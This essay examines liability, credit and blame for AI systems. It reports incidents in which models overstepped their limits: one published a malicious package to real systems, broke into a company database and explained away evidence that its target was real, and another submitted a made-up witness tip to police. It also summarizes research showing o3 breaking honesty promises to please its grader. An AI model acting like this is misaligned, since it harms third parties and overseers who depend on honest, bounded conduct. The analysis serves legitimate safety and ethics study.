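In each of Anthropic's cases, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm involved in the tests.

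The human errors went beyond the connection. Anthropic says that careful checks of every route to the internet and live monitoring of the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The instructions also omitted which systems were off limits. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made isolation more important.

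The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company but treated it as part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

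In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it revised this view in September after a more detailed assessment. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing their task recklessly. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, its behavior barely changed, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

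The September account is more convincing because it rests on these experiments as well as on what the models wrote about their surroundings. A separate case counts against blaming the internet connection alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorized actions. Proper isolation would have prevented the other four incidents, but so would a model that stopped when the evidence suggested the target was real.

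### A false tip about a murder

In a much smaller incident on July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. The model filled out a form about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). It left the name and contact fields blank and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

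The model made up a witness statement and submitted it, which nobody had specifically told it to do. But people had chosen to let it act on live pages they hadn't checked. A model told to perform example tasks can be expected to fill in forms, so keeping it from submitting them was an obvious precaution. Human error seems to explain more of what happened here than it does in the break-ins.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action and says that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The damage may have been minimal, since the false homicide tip sent to the Philadelphia police ended up marked as spam. The police were more upset that Anthropic didn't notify them until October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received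 "false homicide tip"* (2026).

### Who would answer for the software package?

Suppose the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered sues Anthropic in California. (Nothing suggests that it has.) Under AB 316, Anthropic could not argue in its defense that Mythos 5 caused the harm autonomously, so the security company would start with a negligence claim.

Negligence would be the plaintiff's best claim. A model that is told to break into computers and has internet access may well break into the wrong ones, so the kind of harm was foreseeable even if the specific software package wasn't. Anthropic would find it harder to plead surprise because it has reported seeing milder forms of both faults in earlier models. Its later improvements would help the plaintiff less, since American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence.

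Anthropic could still make arguments that don't depend on how autonomous the model was. It could point to Irregular's share of the fault, and perhaps to the security company's scanner, which apparently treated packages from the repository as safe to install. It might also argue that these were purely financial losses, which negligence law often doesn't compensate.

Product liability would be a poor fit because Anthropic was testing the model, not supplying it to the company, and it runs this kind of test before release. The EU directive wouldn't help the company either, because it compensates only natural persons and exempts manufacturers that haven't yet put the product on the market or into service.

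Vicarious liability depends on the people involved, so Mythos 5's recklessness would not count as an employee's wrong, however closely it resembled one. Anthropic would be liable for an employee's carelessness, but companies usually aren't liable for an independent contractor's. A court would therefore need to find out who was supposed to check the internet connection.

A criminal case would be even weaker. The main federal law against hacking requires intentional or knowing access without authorization, and Anthropic's staff thought the target was fictional. The most incriminating evidence is in the model's reasoning. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. If a human employee had written this, a prosecutor could argue that the employee had deliberately ignored the truth. But the law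 doesn't treat a model as having a guilty mind, and no person at the company had reasoned this way. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. If it had knowingly continued with the same connection, its staff could no longer have claimed ignorance.

### Should developers pay for what nobody could foresee?

Supporters of strict liability argue that it is fairer than negligence because the developer profits from the model and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers, while a victim bears the loss alone. The EU directive's preamble calls liability without fault the "sole means" of adequately sharing the risks of modern technology.

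Strict liability can also encourage more care, even for failures that look unforeseeable. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a new kind of test that would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The test is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $3 million. Under negligence, the developer pays for an accident only if a court decides it should have run the test, which is unlikely if nobody has thought of it yet. Under strict liability, the developer pays either way, so it has a reason to look for better tests. This is probably the best argument for strict liability, because what developers can foresee depends partly on how hard they look.

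The incentive is weaker for a company that can't afford the damages. If the developer has only $50 million to lose, the same test saves it an expected $1.5 million, which is less than the test costs. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers may struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened.

Opponents point out that no amount of care can prevent an undiscoverable failure. Strict liability can then affect only whether the developer releases the model, and it may discourage useful releases. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 million, give users another $30 million in benefits and cause $15 million in unforeseeable harm. Releasing it would leave society $25 million better off, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $5 million and so would not release it. If the users' benefit were only $2 million, the harm would outweigh all the benefits and strict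 liability would rightly stop the release. The effect on innovation therefore depends on how much of a model's value its developer can collect. Open research tools are especially vulnerable, which helps to explain why the EU exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The EU's compromise is strict liability with an exception for undiscoverable defects. Member states can remove the exception for certain kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. *Development risks defence in the digital age*, written about the draft directive, argues that the exception should disappear for AI or apply only very narrowly, because the unpredictability of AI would otherwise let manufacturers avoid paying. The final text reduces this danger by making the manufacturer prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. A narrow exception therefore seems reasonable, since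 it doesn't excuse developers who simply failed to look. It will also cover fewer defects as companies publish their failures. After Anthropic's September report, other developers will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known a model might explain away evidence that its target was real.

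## Are credit and blame for a model's output assigned by the same rule?

Ordinary standards don't assign credit and blame by the same rule, at least for users. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that someone who uses generative AI can deserve full blame for a bad result but only a little credit for a good one. If the same holds for developers, one that has to pay for the damage its model does may not deserve much praise when the model proves a theorem.

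The argument that credit and blame follow different rules starts from how people usually judge one another. People can be blamed for harm they cause through recklessness or negligence, even if they didn't intend it, while credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who has ChatGPT write an exam paper deserves little credit for it, however good it is. If the same student posts a generated article full of harmful errors, the fact that they put no work into it doesn't excuse them.

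### The achievement gap

Two members of that group, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, had already called this missing credit an "achievement gap", which exists when work produces something good that no human worker can claim as an achievement. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much time and effort they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily. Automation is largely meant to reduce that effort, and it often moves people from making things to checking them. A translator who once spent a week on a contract and now corrects a model's draft in an hour delivers an equally useful text but has written less of it.

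Danaher and Nyholm extend the point to developers with the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its programmers built and supervised it, but it learned its strategies by itself, and Danaher and Nyholm don't think the programmers were responsible for its winning moves. Unlike a user, who may contribute no skill, the programmers contributed a great deal and deserve credit for a program that plays Go brilliantly. But they didn't direct that skill at any particular move.

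Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds that the thesis can be read in a weak form, that automation may cause achievement gaps, or in a stronger one. The word "gap" is also questionable, because it suggests that somebody ought to be getting credit. When a washing machine cleans a shirt, no such credit is missing, though a laundry worker may have lost a job worth doing well. The same is probably true of a blog post that a model writes from a one-line request. Workers do lose chances to achieve something, but that is different from an achievement that belongs to nobody.

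### One rule or two?

A single rule, judging people by what they themselves contribute, can produce most of the difference between how credit and blame are assigned, so the difference isn't necessarily a double standard. Someone who publishes a generated post after a ten-second glance has been careless, which is a reason to blame them if the post does harm but no reason to credit them if it does good.

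The same rule gives a different result for a careful user:

| | The post helps people | The post harms people |
|---|---|---|
| The user only skimmed it | Little credit, because the user was lucky | Blame for not checking |
| The user checked every claim | Credit for the checking | Little blame if no reasonable check would have found the error |

In the bottom row, the user earns more credit than blame. The asymmetry is therefore partly a result of thinking about careless users.

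Another part of the apparent difference between credit and blame comes from comparing moral blame with credit for skill, when the opposite of moral blame is moral praise. Suppose a man spends thirty seconds asking a model for a letter that will trick a widow out of her savings, and his neighbor spends thirty seconds asking for one that will help the widow claim a pension. The man deserves severe blame and the neighbor deserves some thanks, both because of what they meant to do. Neither deserves credit as a writer, which is a separate judgment about skill.

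Something does remain after clearing this up. Carelessness can be enough for blame, but nothing so easy is enough for credit.

For developers, much depends on whether the judgment is about the model or about one of its outputs. A company can deserve credit for a model that proves hard theorems, or blame for releasing one whose medical advice it never tested, without having foreseen a particular proof or a particular wrong dose. At this level, credit and blame work in much the same way. The asymmetry returns with the individual output, since the company may have to compensate the patient who took the wrong dose but can't call itself the discoverer of the proof. That seems reasonable. An injured patient needs somebody to pay, while a theorem without a human discoverer harms no one. (Patent law reaches a similar result for inventions that no human conceived.)

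### Credit and blame for a blog post

Psychologists first studied credit for AI output by looking at art. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues examined the case of a portrait auctioned by Christie's. They found that people who saw an AI system as more humanlike also assigned it more responsibility, and that describing the system as an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided the credit.

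In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the asymmetry between credit and blame in 2023, with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. They registered their predictions in advance. Each participant read one story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin either wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post then turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

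Robin received 18.5 points less credit in Britain, 24.7 less in the United States and 11.8 less in China for using the standard model than for writing by hand. A programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore. In Britain, the United States and Singapore, Robin received 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalized model than for using the standard one. Credit for using the personalized model was not reliably lower than credit for writing by hand. In China, credit did not differ reliably between the two models.

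Blame changed less. Participants blamed Robin about equally for using either model, except that Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalized one. That difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing by hand. American participants also blamed Robin more for using a model, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. One American participant wrote that people are responsible for what they publish under their own name.

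These results fit the prediction that AI use lowers credit more than blame. But participants gave Robin more blame than credit even for the handwritten post, so AI use can't fully explain the asymmetry. Earp and colleagues also warn that credit and blame were measured on separate scales, which makes the two scores hard to compare. Robin always skims the post, so the experiment covers only careless users.

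The most interesting result for developers concerns the personalized model. Participants seem to have given Robin credit for the training data. If that is right, a poet who trains a model on her own poems would get credit for its verses, but a company that trains one on millions of other people's pages would not get credit on the same grounds. Applying the result to developers is an inference, because Earp and colleagues asked only about the user.

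### Blame for hacking a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about developers, but only in stories about harm. They ran five experiments with British and American participants. In each story, somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated everyone involved from 0 to 100 on how much they caused the losses, how much they deserved blame and how well they could have foreseen what happened.

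In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack the bank. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 and Brown's at 42.2. They rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When Brown explicitly told it to break into the accounts, his blame was about 87 and the AI's 47. When he chose only the goal, his blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal too made almost no further difference. Participants apparently cared who had chosen the crime, but not how independent the AI was beyond that.

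A third experiment swapped the roles. The AI gave the vague instruction, and Brown chose to hack the bank. His blame was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice, so people still expect more of a human.

The fourth experiment added a developer who had behaved badly. In one version, tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped tests that experts thought could have caught the problem.

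| Average rating out of 100 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking; developer ignored its tests: cause | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Same story: blame | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asked only for money; developer skipped tests: cause | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Same story: blame | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

When the user's request was innocent, participants blamed the developer most of the three, even though the developer was the furthest from the crime. They also gave the developer similar ratings for cause and blame across the two stories, so they treated not looking for a danger about as severely as ignoring one.

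Carro and Lagnado think this runs counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts with considerable autonomy. The evidence for that is weak, since both developers had plainly done something wrong, and Matthias's argument is about harm that occurs even when nobody has. A story in which the developer ran every sensible check would test his view much better.

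They also report that adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. With the innocent request, the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 in the second experiment to 38.1 in the fourth. But the stories in the second experiment also said that the user, Brown, wanted the money for a political campaign, and the fourth left this out. In the first experiment, which had neither the campaign nor the developer, his rating was 42.2. Adding the developer may therefore have mattered much less than it seems, although the fourth story also had Brown go grocery shopping while the AI worked, which should have raised his ratings.

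The final experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown made the same innocent request as before, but his rating as a cause was 25, well below his rating in any other experiment in which he made the request.

### What such ratings can show

Ratings like these help predict how jurors, customers and voters will react. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a developer that skips standard safety tests should expect little sympathy. The ratings can also show which facts people consider relevant, such as who chose the crime or whose writing trained the model.

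These findings are much weaker evidence of what anyone deserves. Describing the software in more detail didn't make Brown less responsible. Participants also gave the AI up to 78 points of blame, though Matthias and Sparrow, who disagree about much else, both deny that such a machine can bear any. Some participants may have blamed the AI the way a driver blames the brakes, meaning that it was where things went wrong.

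Neither pair of results directly shows whether developers receive credit and blame by the same rule. Earp and colleagues left out the developer, and Carro and Lagnado left out good outcomes, so no participant judged whether a company that deserves 82 points of blame for a crime would deserve as much credit for a cure.

### Who signs a proof

Mathematicians have had to decide how to assign credit for a model's work in 2026, and they have done so in different ways. Anthropic's paper on the invariant subspace problem appeared under Claude's name. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the accompanying formal proof, and three independent checkers accepted it. Anthropic had done something similar in August, when an unreleased version of Claude raised a lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic (2026), a staff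 member had challenged Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself, and two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper. The company published "Claude's paper" with Claude's explanation of how it had reached the result, and later posted a version Claude had revised.

If these descriptions are accurate, the signature fairly reflects who came up with the ideas, since the employee who issued the challenge contributed a goal and some encouragement. But it is a poor guide to accountability, because Anthropic chose to publish the papers, and critics would have turned to Anthropic if the proofs had been wrong. The company also gives up little by crediting Claude with a theorem, because the credit advertises a model it sells. By contrast, the mathematician in the Associated Press story presented a solution as his own work, done with Claude's help.

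Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song took a third approach to credit in November, in a paper on a fast, deterministic method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight. They signed the paper themselves but wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They verified, simplified and clarified what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had produced. A group of physicists had been similarly explicit in February. In a paper that Roberts (2026) quotes in an online discussion, they wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the key formula and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

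Khanna, Putterman and Song have in effect voluntarily accepted the asymmetry between credit and blame. They disclaim most of the credit for the algorithm, but any mistake in it would be theirs because they said they had verified it. Their statement is also more informative than a signature alone because it separates having the ideas from checking them.

### Blame for missing credit

People can also lose credit when a model reuses their ideas. In August, OpenAI released ten mathematical results from Astra. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas without properly citing them. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognized that one proof used an argument from a paper he co-wrote in 2016. The proof presented the argument as original, which he called deliberate. Francesco Fournier-Facio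 of Cambridge, discussing a different result, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, but he criticized the company's publicity.

The evidence for carelessness is stronger than the evidence for intent. OpenAI announced that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade, and later corrected this. Carelessness is enough for blame, since a mathematician who fails to look for earlier work is at fault even without meaning to steal. OpenAI told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Those standards include citing other people's work, so a correct proof doesn't settle the complaint.

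The same complaint followed a bigger result, OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted it but objected that the company hadn't properly credited the human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

The dispute in September was about unpublished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had been using a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted it after hearing of their progress, which OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck emphatically denied (Scientific American). The pair had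 also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and says he got no answer, though he told readers he was "not accusing anyone of anything" (Smithsonian Magazine). He also insists that the key ideas belong to two other mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba (Scientific American).

Human mathematicians who fail to cite someone's work can often defend themselves by saying they never saw it. The developer of a trained model can't say this on the model's behalf without checking the training data, and even a thorough search may not establish where an idea came from. But only the developer holds the records, so it seems fair to expect it to search. A developer that doesn't can be to blame for a missing citation even if no employee decided to leave it out.

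### Who can answer for a paper

Scientific journals decided early that a model can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has four criteria for authorship. Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought in 2023 that a language model could arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the research and drafting the text, but could not approve the final version in the intended sense or be accountable for the work's accuracy and integrity. *Nature* and *Science* refused AI authors for this reason. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggested acknowledging a model that meets some of the criteria, as papers do for people who contribute but don't qualify as authors. They attached a record of their own use of ChatGPT for brainstorming.

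By this rule, Claude should not have signed the invariant subspace paper, however good its ideas were. The rule doesn't require the human authors to have come up with any of the ideas on their own, or even to understand the paper very well, as long as they accept responsibility for it. This weakness was minor when writing a serious paper required understanding the subject.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to fix this for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which one of them explains the work. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names and are limited to five per author.

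A video is better evidence than a signature, because people who can explain a proof are in a position to find its mistakes and answer questions about it. But a video can't show who thought of the proof. Khanna, Putterman and Song could presumably explain their algorithm very well. Universities that hire mathematicians for their ideas so need other evidence, and a group of theory faculty has proposed a partial solution, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Hiring committees would consider a candidate's earlier works and at most three from July 2026 onward, and test how well the candidate understands them.

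## Do trained systems merely carry out human goals?

When Anthropic put Claude's name on a proof, it treated the model as more than a tool, since nobody lists a telescope as the author of a paper about a new moon. Lovelace, CONTU and the USPTO's current guidance all come close to the instrument view, that AI only carries out goals set by people. It runs together three claims:

- People are among the causes of everything an AI system does.
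- People gave the system every goal it pursues.
- Some person wanted each of its outputs.

The claim about causes is true of every AI system so far, but it is also true of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Doctors choose the drug and the dose, the drug kills the weaker bacteria, and the survivors multiply. Nobody gave the bacteria the aim of resisting treatment or wanted them to resist it. Likewise, nobody gave the model that told dogs from cats the aim of detecting snow.

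Even a system that has exactly the goal its developers gave it can produce results that nobody wants. When a road closes, a navigation app that looks for the fastest route may send 2,000 cars past a primary school.

No person intended the Getty watermarks, so the D.C. Circuit's point that machines have no intentions doesn't help answer this question either.

### Why call it a tool?

In *Computer Systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson defends a view close to the instrument view. She accepts that artifacts have a kind of intentionality, meaning that they are directed at something. A search engine, for example, is designed to respond to queries in certain ways, and it keeps doing so without its designers' involvement. The designers gave it this directedness, and users activate it by typing. Johnson concludes that computer systems belong to the moral world but are not moral agents,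 because they have no mental states and so can't intend to act.

Johnson's account is a good answer to anyone who says that technology is neutral and only its users matter, but it works less well for behavior that training produced by accident. Training is intentional, but not all of its results are intended. Someone who deliberately goes running in new shoes may get blisters without intending to. Her account fits a chatbot's readiness to answer questions much better than it fits the goblins. She also insisted that computer systems will remain products of human decisions however independently they behave, but this is only the claim about causes.

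The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the claim about goals more directly in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She wrote that people determine what robots want and do, if only by specifying how robots acquire their intelligence. But the developer of the snow model specified how it would learn and still didn't determine whether it would learn muzzles or snow.

Bryson's practical argument is stronger. She, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to escape liability. A company might assign its riskiest work to a robot that is legally a person, and victims would win judgments against something with no money. This is a good reason to keep owners answerable, and it doesn't depend on where the robot's goals came from.

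Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a similar argument in an address to AI scientists at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he said that "machines are tools, not persons" and that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility". People who are harmed would then have to confront "a faceless entity".

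Leo XIV denies that machines are persons because they have no body or experiences and don't know love, work or responsibility from the inside. These reasons don't concern where a machine's goals come from. He also said that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people can't adequately foresee or control, so he doesn't seem to assume that a tool does only what people want. He assumes that people must answer for a tool whether or not it does what they want, and most of the courts that have ruled on harmful outputs would agree.

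### When it helps to talk about goals

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), defined an agent, without mentioning minds, as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", or which of its features an observer considers.

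Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine that learns tic-tac-toe, from matchboxes and beads. Someone who sees only its moves sees a player that improves with practice, while someone who watches Michie add and remove beads sees a fixed procedure.

Floridi and Sanders call such agents "accountable" but not responsible. They mean only that the agent is the source of some good or evil, and that people may modify, disconnect or delete it. The agent has no duty to explain or repair anything, and the developer's duties don't change. Their definition of an agent also gives developers a tempting excuse. A company that can inspect the training process shouldn't be allowed to describe its model only at the level its customers see, where the model appears to have changed by itself.

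The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more useful test in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Under this test, a thing has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and goals reliably predicts what it will do. For example, assuming that a chess program wants to win and knows where the pieces are is a far better way to predict its next move than studying its circuits.

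Dennett also answered the claim that a machine's goals really belong to its maker. He imagined someone who wants to be alive in the 25th century and has their body frozen in a capsule, with a robot to protect it. Over 400 years, the robot must find energy, deal with competing robots and make plans its owner couldn't have anticipated. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals belong only to its owner because it exists to serve the owner, then human goals belong only to our genes, because natural selection built us to preserve them.

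The comparison is imperfect because the robot's owner wanted something and genes don't want anything. But it shows that a thing can have its own goal even if it exists for some other purpose. It also suggests that we can investigate whose goal a model is pursuing by finding a situation where two possible goals predict different behavior.

### A broken promise

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs, and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want.

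To separate the two, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and textbooks describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They didn't state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't just imitate behavior it had read about.

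If G is the grader, D the other party and R the rate of some behavior f, the basic measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model does f when it believes that the grader wants f and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it does f when it believes the reverse. A positive result means that the model tends to follow the grader's wishes over the other party's.

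Early trials showed that the documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In those trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. It was still trying to please the leadership, but its behavior looked like obedience to EU law.

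Most of the tests used trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The most striking test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
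|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises about as often without the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Believing that the grader valued honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. Both figures for the early version are well below its normal rate, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

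Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, while its choices between other parties changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that customers used. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. One attempt on a different model can't refute the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every developer's training produces reward-seekers.

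### How a habit gets a purpose

Dennett's test can identify a goal without explaining where it came from. Ruth Millikan's theory of functions, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), offers an explanation that needs no designer. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and passed them on. Similarly, some resistant bacteria have pumps whose function is to expel antibiotics. Human choices drove the selection of these pumps, even though their function is the opposite of what doctors wanted.

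Training keeps behaviors that raise a model's score, so a behavior can have a function that nobody intended. Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart pumps blood without pursuing anything.

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) comes closer to explaining goals by examining how an animal learns during its life. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing then brings food. Some state in its brain registers the tone, and that state comes to control the pressing because it registers the tone. Dretske thinks the rat then acts for a reason of its own, unlike a fuel gauge, whose needle means "empty" because people decided it should.

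A trained model's internal states gained their roles through learning, but people chose the reward. People also choose the reward when they train a rat to press a lever, yet the rat presses it to get food, not to further the experimenter's goals. The bigger difference between the two is that the rat wanted food before the experiment began, whereas the model starts with no wants that the reward could satisfy.

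Some learned habits probably have no function. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example is a toy that lets small balls fall through a hole. If all the small balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action initially displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

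The study uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose 40% of a model's answers contain a joke, and training makes these answers 1.2 times as likely because they are also clearer. The covariance of w and z is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, so the share of answers containing a joke rises to 48%, even though the reward doesn't depend on jokes.

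The goblins could have spread in either way, though OpenAI wanted neither. Its reward may have favored the creature words themselves or a whimsical style that tended to include them. In the first case the words had the function of raising the score, and in the second they just came along with the style, like the green balls.

### Why varied training might favor pleasing the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

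Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 10,000 updates. If all of them concern spreadsheets, the habit of checking the totals may get reinforced 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 100 kinds of task, that habit gets reinforced only about 100 times. The habit of asking what the grader will check helps with every task, so all 10,000 updates can reinforce it.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real training, not a finding.

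However, variety alone can't explain why a model would favor pleasing the grader over helping its users, because asking "What does the user want?" is just as general a strategy. Pleasing the grader has an advantage only when the grader rewards something users don't want, such as code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Developers can look for such mistakes and fix them, so they have some influence over which strategy training favors.

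### Is pleasing a grader a human goal?

People built the grader and decided what it should reward, so a model that tries to score well on it is in one sense following a human standard. But the developers wanted honest answers and working code, and they used the grader to get them. Similarly, a history teacher sets an exam because she wants her students to understand the French Revolution. If one of them cares only about grades, he didn't get that goal from her, even though she wrote the exam.

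It might be better to call the tendency a distorted version of a human goal. That description fits a model that tries to make tests pass, because passing tests is an imperfect version of writing good code. It fits the late version of o3 poorly, because that model's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader preferred, even when it had read that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A distorted version of "be honest" should still include some tendency toward honesty, but this model's honesty seems to have depended mostly on the grader.

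Selection alone can't settle which goal a system has. Philosophers have long argued about whether the frog, which snaps at flies but also at small dark pellets, is after flies or small dark things. Its ancestors survived because the small dark things they ate were usually flies, so its history fits both answers. A model's training history is ambiguous in the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, because the model could be pursuing either the reward or what the developers want. The fictional documents separated these two goals for o3, as pellets separate flies from small dark things for frogs.

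The tendency in the late version of o3 looks like a new goal, at least in Dennett's sense of "goal", with human causes, rather than a human goal or a distorted version of one. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the answer could matter a great deal when no grader is evaluating the model.

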